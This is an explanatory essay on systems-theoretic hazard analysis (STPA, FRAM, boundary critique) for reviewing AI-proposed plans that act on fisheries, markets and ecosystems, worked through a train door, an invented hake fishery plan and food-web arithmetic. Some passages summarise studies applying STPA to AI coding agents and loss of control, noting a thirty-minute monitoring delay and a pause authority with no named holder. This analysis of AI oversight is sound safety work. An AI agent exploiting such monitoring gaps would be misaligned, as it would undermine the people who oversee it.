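# System models for plans that act on markets, institutions and ecosystems

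## What does a systems-theoretic hazard analysis need to know about a system?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before the harm occurs. Most older techniques start by examining which parts of a machine might break, how likely that is, and what would follow. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis starts with control. It treats a system as a set of controllers (people, organisations or software), each acting on something and getting information back, and looks for ways that control could be inadequate.

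This kind of analysis has a new use in reviewing plans drawn up by AI systems. Suppose an AI planner proposes a course of action, human reviewers judge it, and an executor (an agency, a company or another piece of software) then carries out whatever they approve. Before approving a plan, the reviewers want to know what could go wrong.

A plan can do harm even when each step, checked on its own, is lawful and does its job, because two sound steps can interact badly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from the coast of Washington state, where a local car-rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Although the device, the cars and the ferries had all worked as designed, nobody could drive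 the rental cars ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

According to the Handbook, checking parts separately and then adding up the results is sound only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the remaining interactions must be simple enough to examine two parts at a time. Older electromechanical equipment came close to meeting these assumptions, but systems with a lot of software and people often don't meet them.

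### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built an alternative on this observation and set it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She calls it STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Safety means keeping that behaviour within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well. A broken part is one of the things that can lead a system to violate a constraint. Controls include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulators, insurance and self-interest.

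A reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in 2014 shows what the model adds. Leveson (2026) describes it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. After replacing the catalyst, operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene as part of restarting the plant. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the exhaust to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst even though every safety device had worked as designed.

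This explanation came after the event, so it doesn't prove that a better analysis would have caught the problem. The plant's own hazard analysts held the same false belief as everyone else. But the case does show that a search for broken parts would have found none.

### The four steps, worked on a train door

STAMP is a view of how accidents happen, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure built on it. The four steps of STPA are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and write loss scenarios. An invented train-door controller is simple enough to illustrate all four steps. The most similar published example is an interlock in *Engineering a Safer World*, where a controller must cut the power to a high-energy source whenever someone opens the door to it.

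The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders regard as unacceptable. For the train, one loss is that a passenger is killed or injured, and the other is that the line stops running. The analyst then draws the system boundary, which separates what counts as the system from what counts as its environment. Leveson and Thomas advise that the system include the parts that the designers have some control over. The system therefore includes the train, its doors, the door software and the driver, while passengers, platforms and weather are part of the environment.

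With a boundary in place the analyst can name hazards. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. The train has at least these:

- A door is open while the train is moving, or while it stands away from a platform and there is no emergency.
- A door closes on a person.
- Passengers cannot get out through the doors in an emergency.
- The doors will not shut at a platform, so the train cannot leave.

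A wet rail is not a hazard in this sense, because the people running the train don't control the rain. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the system, such as "the doors must stay shut while the train is moving".

The next task is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with control actions going down and feedback coming up. The driver, at the top, sends requests to open or close the doors to a software door controller, which commands the door motors. The feedback consists of the door positions, readings from an obstruction sensor and wheel-speed sensors, a signal from a beacon that detects the platform, and a lamp that shows the driver when all the doors are shut. Every controller also has a process model, an internal representation of the state and behaviour of the thing it controls. The driver holds this model mentally, and the software stores it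 as a few values: train stationary or moving, platform present or absent, and each door open or shut.

Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a fault. The Handbook mentions controllers that issue commands without the feedback needed to choose them well, and pairs of controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component and have no way to detect the conflict.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are control actions that lead to a hazard when given or withheld in a particular context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which are the columns of the table.

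| Control action | Not given when needed | Given when harmful | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | There is a fire aboard a stationary train and the doors stay shut | The train is moving | There is a fire aboard a stationary train and the doors open only after a long delay | The motors stop holding the doors open while people are still stepping off |
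| Close | The train is about to leave with a door still open | Someone is standing in the doorway | The doors close before the warning tone has sounded | The motors stop before the doors are fully shut, or go on pressing against a trapped arm |

Every entry carries a context, and the context does the work. If opening the doors were always dangerous, no engineer would have given the controller that command. The entries also describe the true state of the train. What the controller took the state to be comes in later, as a possible cause. (The last column applies only to actions that have a duration. The interlock's power-on and power-off commands are momentary, so the book marks that column "not applicable".)

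Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, in the sense that any unsafe control action will fall under one of them. The analyst may still overlook a context or leave a controller out of the diagram.

The fourth step produces loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct one could fail to take effect. For example, a train's doors might open while it is moving because a speed sensor has broken, which any older technique would find. But the doors might also open when the sensors are working. Suppose the driver brakes hard at the platform on a wet evening, the wheels lock, and the train slides the last few metres. The wheel-speed sensors correctly report that the wheels are not turning, and the beacon correctly reports a platform. The software, as specified, treats zero wheel speed as a stationary train. The driver has already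 pressed "open", so the doors open, and a passenger leaning on one falls out of the moving train.

The process model was wrong in this scenario, even though no part broke, because a train can still be moving when its wheels have stopped. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem in aircraft brakes, where a locked wheel gives a reading of zero while the aircraft is still moving. They list four ways a process model can become wrong: the feedback is incorrect, the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, the feedback arrives late or never, or the design doesn't provide it. The sliding train fits the second, though one could equally say that the design lacked a measure of the train's speed over the ground.

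A loss scenario can also start from a correct command. For example, the controller orders all doors to close, but a technician has switched one of them to manual, so its motor doesn't respond.

The sliding-train scenario leads to a new constraint that the controller must not open the doors based on wheel speed alone. The designers could add a sensor that does not depend on the wheels, or make the controller wait a few seconds after the wheels stop. Waiting would also delay opening the doors in a fire, so the analyst has to recheck the table for the changed design. *Engineering a Safer World* makes the same point about adding a warning light to the interlock, since the bulb can burn out.

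On larger systems, the analysis can find hazards that are less obvious in advance. One of the book's examples is a missile-interceptor system. Its software could send the command to ready a launch station for firing when operators had entered "weapons free" and the system had at least one active track, a radar contact that might be an incoming missile. Three criteria could make a track inactive, and operators could switch off any of them. The designers had not considered that an operator might switch off all three. Tracks would then never become inactive, and a single mistaken "weapons free" entry would ready the launch station when there was no threat.

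The Handbook claims that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older techniques found, and many more. Leveson is more guarded in 2026, at least about HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the standard technique in the process industry, which works through deviations from intended operation. She writes that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. Her best example is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of the carbon-dioxide removal unit of a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had produced 436 recommended actions before the unit started up, but had not noticed that a valve function was missing, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire anticipated its causes, with less than half as many people and less than half the time. The result is encouraging,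 but it comes from one plant and one incident, and Leveson, who reports it, invented STPA.

### What the method relies on

STPA works on a train because trains meet six conditions that an engineer hardly notices. Each needs checking for a plan that acts on something larger than a machine.

- **An agreed boundary.** In the Handbook's nuclear example, the wind and the nearby city lie outside the system and the release of radioactive material lies inside, because engineers can do something only about the release. The choice gets harder when the system is an institution. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to the coding agents that a generic AI developer runs internally, and drew the boundary at the edge of the company. They kept the analysis to the developer's own losses and treated harms to society as losses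 for a higher-level stakeholder, on the ground that mixing the two would leave it too diffuse to produce requirements. That seems reasonable, but it does mean that somebody else has to do the other analysis.
- **Identifiable controllers.** The same study found four control actions in the public record with no named executor, among them the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. The companies may well have someone in the role, but an outside analyst cannot ask what an unnamed controller believes or what feedback reaches it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, restrict themselves to a simple control loop and list systems in which no single controller exists among the cases they have yet to address.
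- **Control actions that someone can list.** An action missing from the list gets no row in the table. The list can be coarse at first, since an analyst may write "climb" and only later split it into pitch and thrust, and work can start with a single controller, action and process.
- **Feedback that arrives in time.** The Moerdijk operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and added heat. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar worry about a monitoring delay of thirty minutes, set against the speed at which a coding agent acts.
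- **Process models that someone can compare with reality.** The analyst of the train door can write "while the train is moving" because the train's speed is a fact that one could establish without asking the door software. The interlock's process model goes a step further and includes the value "unknown" for the position of the door. At Moerdijk the comparison was possible and did not happen, even though the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites.
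- **Someone able to impose the resulting constraints.** A railway can order a new sensor. The people who ran the ferries did not design the rental company's anti-theft device. This is why Leveson and Thomas confine hazards to states that the system's designers and operators can control or manage. They add that control does not imply obedience: air traffic control has authority over pilots, who may still disregard an instruction to keep a flight safe.

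A system can meet one of these conditions only partly and still be worth analysing. The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts, given the same sources, would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to let others audit such judgements. An STPA is therefore closer to an argument than to a measurement, and a second team's diagram is useful to reviewers.

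### System models and world models

The control structure, the process models and the boundary together make up what one may call a system model. It sets down who can do what, to what, and on what information. A world model is a different thing: it predicts what happens in the world if someone takes a given action. (Some AI safety researchers hope for formal world models, against which a machine could check a plan by proof.)

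The train analysis above needed only the fact that wheels can lock while a train is still moving. A world model of the sliding train would predict how far it slides on a wet rail from a given speed, and perhaps the chance that somebody is leaning on a door at the time, but the analysis used neither.

Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure is not a simulation and can't be run. It often contains components, such as people, for which no executable model exists. STPA also doesn't require probabilities. It is a worst-case method, so the analyst can require designers to prevent a bad case without first deciding whether it is likely.

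The difficulty of forecasting an economy does not by itself prevent the analysis. Forecasts of inflation two years out are unreliable, but an analyst can identify possible unsafe control actions without one. The analyst can draw the loop in which a central bank sets an interest rate, statistics come back some weeks later, and the rate-setters hold beliefs about how prices respond. "The bank cuts rates while inflation is already accelerating" is then a candidate for an unsafe control action, which late statistics or a mistaken belief about prices could cause.

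STPA can do without magnitudes and odds, but it needs some causal knowledge of what can happen and in which direction an action pushes the system. According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a process model contains the current state of the system, the ways the process can change state, and the required relationships among its variables. The ways the process can change state amount to a small predictive model, and an analyst can't call that model flawed without knowing something about how the process really behaves. Calling a control action unsafe also requires causal knowledge, because it means claiming that the action leads to a hazard in some environment. For a train, mechanics supplies this knowledge. It is much less certain to be available where experts dispute even the direction of an effect, as they might over the fishery plan, an invented case in which an AI proposes to restore a hake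 stock by culling seals, cutting catch quotas and letting boats trade them.

Because STPA leaves out likelihoods, an analyst can use it to rank scenarios by the severity of the losses they lead to, but not to weigh a plan's risks against its expected benefits or against the risks of doing nothing. Engineers can often accept this limit, because they usually respond to a scenario by changing the design until it can no longer occur. But reviewers may have to approve or reject a plan whose bad scenarios they can't design away.

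In a footnote to the Handbook, Leveson distinguishes the basic system theory behind STAMP from complexity theory, which grew out of it later to explain the adaptive, non-linear behaviour common in nature and in social organisations. She writes that basic system theory is enough for engineering, including the engineering of organisations. That judgement concerns things people design, so it does not cover fish stocks and covers markets only in part.

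## Where does the analysis break down when a plan acts on an open-ended system?

A system is open-ended when nobody can fully list its members, rules or links, and when these may change in response to a plan. A fishery is open-ended because boats come and go, prices change what crews do, and animals that no agency counts eat the fish, so nobody can list its parts the way an engineer can list every door, sensor and driver on a train. STPA still works for much of the analysis of the invented fishery plan before problems appear.

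### The fishery plan

Every particular of this plan is invented. A coastal state has a hake stock that has been shrinking for twenty years, and its fisheries authority asks an AI planner how to rebuild it. The planner proposes three measures:

- Hunters cull a fixed number of seals each year for three years, because seals eat hake.
- The authority cuts the total permitted catch of hake by a third.
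- Boats may sell or lease their quotas (their shares of that catch) to one another. Boats that fish cheaply would then do more of the fishing, and the others would receive money for stopping.

A panel of reviewers must tell the minister whether to approve the plan, which the authority would carry out. The authority surveys the stock once a year, and each boat reports what it lands.

The losses are easy to name. The hake stock could collapse, fishing towns could lose their income, people could die at sea, and the seals or another species could vanish from the coast. The reviewers may rank these losses differently but would probably all accept the list. Hazards are a little harder to name. One is that boats and seals together remove hake faster than the stock replaces them, and another is that a town's boats hold no quota while the town has no other work.

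The reviewers can then draw part of the control structure in an afternoon.

| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback | Where the method's conditions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries authority | Boats | Sets the total catch, allots quotas, approves transfers, fines offenders | Landing reports, yearly survey | Quota can change hands every day, but the survey comes once a year |
| Fisheries authority | Seals, through the hunters | Issues and withdraws cull permits | Carcass counts, an occasional count from the air | Nobody has established how many more hake survive for each seal killed |
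| Quota brokers | Boats | Quote prices, match sellers with buyers | Offers and sales | They answer to nobody in the diagram and would have no business without the plan |
| Fish buyers | Boats | Set prices, refuse some fish | Landings, demand abroad | They answer to nobody in the diagram |
| Courts | Fisheries authority | Suspend the cull or the quota rules | Lawsuits | They act only when somebody sues, on grounds the authority cannot list in advance |
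| Seals | Hake | Eat them | How easily they find hake | Nobody can give a seal a new instruction |

Calling seals a controller stretches the word, but leaving them out would hide a large part of what the plan does.

Even this partial diagram helps reviewers find problems without a forecast of the stock. For example, one unsafe control action is "the authority leaves the total catch unchanged while boats are killing hake faster than the stock can replace them". This could happen if a boat that has used up its hake quota keeps fishing for sole. Its nets also bring up hake, which the crew throws back dead because landing them would be illegal. Every landing report is accurate, but the authority treats the landings as the catch, much as the train software treated still wheels as a still train. Cutting quotas makes this more likely because boats use them up sooner. The reviewers can ask for cameras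 on board, or for a rule that lets a boat lease quota to cover hake it has already caught.

### Where the diagram gives out

On a railway, the chain of authority ends at a company or regulator that can order a change, but the fishery diagram has nobody at the top with that power. The fishery authority can fine a boat, but it cannot tell a fish buyer in another country what to pay, and a court can overrule the authority without taking on any responsibility for the hake. If the analysis produces the constraint "buyers must not reward the landing of undersized fish", the reviewers have nobody to send it to.

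An analyst can list the authority's own control actions on one page, but not everything a boat owner can do with a tradeable quota. An owner may fish it, lease it, sell it, borrow against it, or hold it until the price rises. An owner may also put the quota into a company and sell the company, which would get round any limit on transfers because the quota changes hands without a transfer appearing in the register. An analyst who thinks of this can add it to the table, but every new rule gives owners a reason to think of something else.

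Feedback is also slow relative to the plan. A young hake that survives because of the cull would need some years to reach a catchable size, so the three-year cull could end before the yearly survey showed any effect. Carlucci and colleagues worried about a half-hour monitoring delay for coding agents. The delay here is years, but in both cases the harm can be complete before anyone detects it.

Some of the actors who will affect a plan don't exist when it is analysed. In the invented fishery, a hake quota is now useless to anyone without a boat. Once boat owners can sell it, an investor can buy quota, lease it back to crews year by year, and wait for the stock to recover and the price to rise. Even a careful study of the present fishery would not find this speculator. The speculator also limits what the authority can do later, because if it tries to end the trading, people who bought quota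 in good faith will challenge it in court.

### Four defects with different remedies

These problems have different remedies. Some arise because the reviewers don't know about structure that already exists. A fish processor may already finance half the fleet and tell it where to land. Seals may also eat a fish that preys on young hake, so culling them could harm the hake stock. Reviewers can investigate such links by reading the loan contracts and examining what is in seals' stomachs.

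Alongside STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which checks an outline of intended controls for missing or inconsistent parts. They applied it to AI developers' published safety frameworks and found about fifty such parts. Where public evidence was not enough to tell whether a developer met a requirement, they recorded what the developer would have to disclose.

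Investigating a system before approving a plan helps much less when the system's structure changes afterwards. The diagram may be right when the minister signs and wrong two years later, when half the boats have gone and three firms own the remaining quota. It helps to date the diagram, list the signs that it is no longer accurate (such as a drop in the number of separate quota holders), and make someone responsible for redoing the analysis when those signs appear.

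Strategic responses are harder to deal with than ordinary change, such as a storm that wrecks the harbour, because skippers can find out where the authority has put its observers before they act. People can also shape the feedback. If the authority monitors the number of quota holders, one firm can register twelve companies and be counted as twelve holders. The reviewers need to look for ways to profit from the rules, preferably by paying someone to try, and remove the profit where they can.

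Reviewers may also agree on every fact and still disagree about where to draw the system's boundary. Suppose everyone expects quota to move from a small northern port to a large southern one. The authority's economists regard this as the plan working as intended, while people in the northern port regard it as a loss. More data or monitoring would not settle the disagreement. Someone entitled to make the decision has to decide whose losses count.

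A single actor can involve several of these defects. The quota speculator, for example, is new, acts strategically, and has losses that some people would leave out of the analysis. It still matters which defect an authority is dealing with. If it mistakes the quarrel between the ports for a lack of data, it will commission a study that does not settle the quarrel.

### Whose losses count

*A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, by Werner Ulrich, presents a method for arguing about boundaries. Ulrich holds that any claim about an improvement rests on boundary judgments, which are decisions, often unspoken, about which facts and values are relevant. Boundaries, facts and values depend on one another. In the invented plan, once someone counts the northern port's decline as a loss, the price of leased quota there changes from a detail to something the authority ought to measure.

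Ulrich sorts boundary issues under four headings: where a proposal's purpose comes from, who controls what it needs to succeed, what experience and expertise support it, and what makes it legitimate. Each heading covers three questions, and the analyst asks all twelve twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. Three of the questions are enough to show how the method works on the fishery plan.

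One question is who benefits from the plan. td-net's *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a guide for researchers, repeats Ulrich's example of a plan to introduce a new farming method. A critic who is unsure which local people have the means and skills to adopt the method can ask whether the plan will serve only those who do. Tradeable quota raises a similar doubt because it favours owners with cash or credit, who can buy when others have to sell. Deckhands own no quota, so nobody pays them to stop fishing. If the plan ought to benefit fishing towns and not only boat owners, the analysis needs to include the hazard that an owner sells out while the crew has no other work.

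A plan may also depend on things the authority doesn't control. If the hake swim into a neighbouring state's waters, other boats can catch whatever the home fleet leaves. The authority has no power over those boats, so the usual advice is to treat them as part of the environment, and a worst-case analysis would assume that they catch a great deal. If the reviewers ask who ought to be in control, they might also demand an agreement with the neighbour before any quota cut.

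The legitimacy question concerns people who bear the effects of the decision but have no part in making it. They include people in the northern port, those who want the seals left alive, and whoever hopes to fish for hake in thirty years. The minister's appointed panel can list these people, but it is less clear that it has the right to decide against them.

Ulrich maintains that no theory or method can establish the right boundary. He calls the choice a question of legitimacy rather than validity, and says experts have no more standing on such questions than anyone else. This seems right for the quarrel between the ports, but whether the hake cross the border is a factual question that a tagging study could answer. Someone who dismisses an unwelcome finding as "your boundary judgment" is misusing Ulrich's idea.

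Ulrich also admits that choosing which stakeholders to consult is itself a boundary judgment. He relies on democratic institutions to make the final decision. That works only where an institution represents everyone affected, which is not the case here because the neighbouring country's fishers do not vote for this minister.

Two published studies of AI systems avoided most of this difficulty by setting a narrow system boundary. Carlucci and colleagues include three controllers in their STPA: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. They define eight hazards and six losses.

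Because the analysis stops at the company's edge, all six losses belong to the developer:

- its intellectual property
- its adherence to its own standards
- its reputation
- its revenue
- its legal standing
- its control over its own code and infrastructure

Harm to an outsider counts only if the company loses one of these as a result. A fishery analysis done the same way would list the authority's budget, lawsuits and reputation, and the northern port would appear as a source of complaints. That boundary suits a developer but would not suit the fishery plan's reviewers, because nearly everything the plan is meant to achieve happens outside the authority.

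Barrett and colleagues use a simple control loop that leaves out systems without a single controller. They also leave out regulators, effects between systems, and interactions among several AI agents. Most rows in the fishery table fall into one of these categories.

They argue that such a model is worth attempting even where no effective control structure is possible, because it may help designers understand that a system is uncontrollable and should not be built. A fishery diagram with no controller at the top could serve as a similar warning.

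### A method without a hierarchy

If the trouble lies in asking who controls whom, an analysis could leave that question out, as the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) does. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel first published its principles in 2004, according to *Guidance on FRAM* (2024) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. A FRAM model consists of functions, or things that somebody or something does, and the links between them.

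A function can have up to six aspects. The input is what the function transforms or what starts it, and the output is what it produces. A precondition must hold before the function begins, a resource is something it uses up, a control regulates it, and time limits when it can happen. The output of one function becomes an input, precondition, resource, control or time limit for another. The analyst then asks how ordinary variation in several functions could combine into a bad outcome, even if none of them fails.

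In the invented fishery, the function "to catch hake" has quota as a precondition, fuel as a resource and the fishing season as a time limit. The quota has to come from somewhere, so the analyst adds "to lease out quota". Buying quota to lease out takes money, so the analyst also adds "to lend against quota". The analyst has followed the links from a fishing boat to a bank without having to say who commands whom. This is an advantage over a control hierarchy when many of the actors are brokers, buyers and lenders.

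The analyst still has to stop adding links somewhere. Under the rules in *How to Build a FRAM Model*, a guide on the method's website, every aspect that the analyst describes must connect to another function, and the modelling software circles any unconnected aspect in red. To stop the model growing indefinitely, the analyst can end a chain with a placeholder that supplies or receives something and needs no description of its own. These placeholders are typically background functions, and in practice they mark the boundary of the analysis. Under the rule in *First steps* (Hollnagel, 2017), foreground functions must have defined inputs, but background functions need not. An analyst who doesn't want to model banks further can therefore set the boundary there by making lending a background function.

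In an open-ended system, consistent use of the method may not find all the relevant functions, although the guide claims it will. The guide calls a model complete when every aspect connects, but the software checks only the aspects that somebody has entered. If nobody has written down that hake fishing depends on the price of sole, no red ring appears to flag the omission.

Carlucci and colleagues also built a FRAM model with four foreground and two background functions. They held the background functions, including the setting of policies and permissions, steady for the length of a single coding task. But one of the four patterns they report is that those policies drift over weeks and months. Staff add exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while review requirements stay the same as the volume of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but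 they all weaken the controls.

A FRAM boundary holds only for a stated period, because a function can be steady for an afternoon and unsteady over three months. The quota law, for example, is background during one fishing trip, but it is one of the things most likely to change over the decade that hake might need to recover.

FRAM has two further limits for a plan that nobody has yet carried out. It is designed for work that analysts can observe, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public documents about how work is supposed to go. In the invented case, the fishery reviewers could watch crews fishing, but nobody trades hake quota yet, so they would have to analyze the trading from the scheme's design. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is not built for a skipper who dumps fish where the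 observers aren't looking. FRAM can help uncover unknown structure, and repeated use can track structure that changes, but strategic responses have to be analyzed another way.

### What an accident tells the analyst

There is good evidence that STAMP works on institutions as well as machines. In May 2000, manure from a farm contaminated a well in Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800. Some 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. In *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, Leveson, Daouk and colleagues diagrammed the control structure behind the town's water, including the provincial ministries, the local health unit, the testing laboratories and the utility, both as designed and as it was by the time of the accident. Many of the feedback loops had disappeared in between.

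One of these loops carried laboratory results. When government laboratories did almost all the testing, they were supposed to report bad results directly to the environment ministry and the local medical officer under a guideline. In 1996 the province closed its laboratories and private ones took over, but the guideline never became law. By May 2000 Walkerton was using a laboratory that did not know the guideline existed and considered its results confidential. The laboratory reported *E. coli* in the water only to the utility's manager, who concealed this when health officials telephoned him.

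Leveson and colleagues use the term asynchronous evolution for cases where one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. Farms around the town had once kept 50 or 60 animals at a time, but a single new farm might keep 1,200 hogs and produce as much waste as 60,000 people.

In *Engineering Financial Safety* (2012), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, Spencer applied STAMP to a market. She treated the near-insolvency of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 as an engineering accident. There was no physical process to analyse, so she used the balance sheet instead, since assets must always equal liabilities plus equity. She modelled "the market" as a controller because no trader at the bank could change the balance sheet unless someone outside was willing to deal.

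Rumour was hard to analyse because a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is failing, whereas a dam does not crack because people believe it is cracked. The safety constraints were also hard to define. A bank required to "be able to repay all its debts at all times" could not make a profit. The fishery reviewers would have the same problem with "no port may lose quota", which would stop most of the trading that the plan relies on.

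Spencer's thesis shows that one can draw a control structure for a market. It is weaker evidence that doing so reveals anything new, which she says was not her aim. She merged all the federal regulators into one box and all the bank's departments into another because she didn't know how control worked inside them. "The market" is also a single box, which hides the entry and exit of particular actors. She could not find a single controller at the top of the structure, took this to be a fault in American financial regulation, and recommended one overall regulator. She may well be right, but another analyst could take the same absence as a sign that a hierarchical model doesn't fit the system.

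Both studies look back at an accident, so the analyst can use the known loss to decide what to include. Livestock farms belong in the Walkerton diagram because manure reached the well, and the analyst can leave out the county's many other activities that did not affect it. Someone reviewing the well in 1978, when the utility built it, would have had to consider everything that might one day get into the groundwater.

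An accident also produces evidence. For Walkerton, Leveson and colleagues took almost all their facts from the official inquiry and a magazine article by a local farmer. Spencer had press accounts and the testimony of Bear Stearns executives to a national commission. Reviewers of the fishery plan have no such testimony from quota speculators, because there are none yet. Boat owners can also read the conditions that the reviewers attach to the plan and adjust to them, whereas the events at Walkerton and Bear Stearns were already over when they were analyzed.

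Hindsight doesn't account for everything, however, because people had noticed problems at Walkerton before the accident. In 1978 officials suggested controls on land use around the well. In 1997 the province's health minister asked for a law to make sure that the authorities would hear of bad test results. In January 2000 staff at the environment ministry warned that there was no longer any mechanism for this. These people had found an important gap by looking at who reported what to whom, without needing a simulation. The fishery reviewers could expect to find similar gaps.

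But the officials who warned about the laboratories were looking at a reporting loop that the province had cut, and such a loop leaves a record, whereas trading in hake quota has left none. The Walkerton study also follows only the danger that led to deaths, so we can't learn from it how many other dangers nobody warned about, or how many warnings were not followed by harm.

The reviewers can therefore always draw a control structure for the invented fishery plan, and they can usually improve it, but they have no reason to think it is complete. Railway engineers have a fairly good reason to think theirs is, because they built the train, keep a list of its parts and know how earlier trains went wrong. Barrett and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee to find every hazard, and this applies to trains too. But an analyst studying a train is most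 likely to miss an unusual context for a known command, whereas the fishery reviewers could miss an entire group of people with their own plans for the quota.

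## Can an ecosystem be modelled well enough to predict what a plan will do?

In the invented fishery plan, hunters kill seals so that more hake survive. If killing seals reduces the number of hake instead, the cull is an unsafe control action, so the reviewers need to know at least the direction of the effect before the minister signs. Ecologists have a standard method for working out such effects, which also shows why the direction can be impossible to determine even when everyone agrees on which species eat which.

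### A small food web, worked by hand

Ecologists call a disturbance a "press" if it is sustained, like a permanent cull, rather than brief, like a storm. Ives, Carpenter and Dennis (1999), in *Community interaction webs and zooplankton responses to planktivory manipulations*, describe a species' response to a disturbance as a combination of the direct effect on its own growth and indirect effects through other species.

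Ecologists add up these effects using a community matrix, a table with a row and a column for each species. Each entry gives the effect of a small increase in the column species on the growth of the row species. In the invented example, seals eat hake with strength s and another fish with strength q, and that fish eats hake with strength p.

| Effect on the growth of | More hake | More of the other fish | More seals |
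|---|---|---|---|
| Hake | −1 | −p | −s |
| The other fish | 0 | −1 | −q |
| Seals | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The −1 entries stand for self-limitation, meaning a species grows more slowly as it becomes more crowded. The zeros leave out the benefit predators get from their food, which keeps the arithmetic short.

After a press begins, the populations shift until gains and losses balance again. Call the matrix A, the press b and the long-run changes in abundance x. At the new balance Ax + b = 0, so x = −A⁻¹b. In words, the long-run change is minus the inverse of the matrix times the press. A press that removes one unit of seals gives these changes:

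- seals: −1
- the other fish: +q
- hake: s − pq

Hake gain s because fewer seals eat them, and lose pq because the other fish grows more numerous and eats more of them. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.5, hake rise by 0.1 if q is 0.4 and fall by 0.1 if q is 0.8. The gain and loss cancel at q = 0.6. Whether the cull helps hake therefore depends on how heavily seals feed on the other fish, a species the plan doesn't mention.

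Putting the predators' benefit back into the matrix changes the size of the answer but not its sign, provided that the community is stable (it returns to balance after a small disturbance). But the self-limitation of the other fish matters. If it is half as strong, that fish gains twice as much from the cull, and hake go down by 0.1 even when q is 0.4. It is hard to see how anyone would measure this self-limitation in the open sea.

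The formula gives only the final change in hake numbers, and the earlier changes may be misleading. Hake benefit from the cull at once, while the other fish needs time to multiply. With q at 0.8, hake first rise by almost 0.09, fall below their starting number after about 2.3 units of time, and then settle 0.1 below it. (One unit is the time a species takes to recover about two-thirds of the way from a disturbance.) If a unit is two years, the cull would appear to be working for more than four years. The plan's cull lasts only three years, after which the seals could recover, so a press only roughly represents it.

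### Signs without numbers

Since the strengths of the links are hard to measure, an analyst might try using only their directions, a method called qualitative loop analysis. The analyst marks each link plus or minus, traces every route from the disturbed species to the species of interest, and multiplies the signs along each route. The direct route from seals to hake is negative, but the route through the other fish is positive because seals reduce a fish that reduces hake.

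Each route also has a weight that depends on the species it bypasses, which is why the other fish's self-limitation affected the hake result. If the weighted effects of all the routes have the same direction, the overall effect has that direction for any interaction strengths that keep the community stable. Here the weighted effects differ in direction, so loop analysis cannot determine whether the overall effect on hake is positive or negative.

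The number of routes grows quickly as species are added, and so does the chance that their effects conflict. In *The indeterminacy of ecological interactions as perceived through press perturbations* (1988), the ecologist Peter Yodzis repeatedly assigned random but plausible strengths to the links in published food webs and found that many long-run effects changed direction from one draw to the next. Berlow and colleagues (2004) trace back to the 1970s the complaint that a food web without link strengths is of little use for predicting what happens when one species is disturbed.

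Yodzis later studied seals and hake in the Benguela ecosystem off southern Africa. The David Suzuki Foundation's *Ideology not ecology guiding seal cull decisions*, an article against culling, refers to a South African study that found 28 million possible outcomes between hake and fur seals. The number makes more sense as a count of routes through a food web than as a count of things that can happen to a hake stock. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the effect of a long route is the product of the strengths of its links, and if most of them are small, the route contributes almost nothing.

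A much smaller model of the same fishery produced a firmer result. It contained the two species of Cape hake, the fur seals, other predatory fish and the fishing fleet. In this model, reducing the number of seals did very little for the hake fishery and could even harm it. Changing most of the uncertain numbers did not overturn this result. This is useful evidence that a cull would not help the fishery much, although it depends on the modellers having chosen the right few groups.

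### Cats, rabbits and a virus on Macquarie Island

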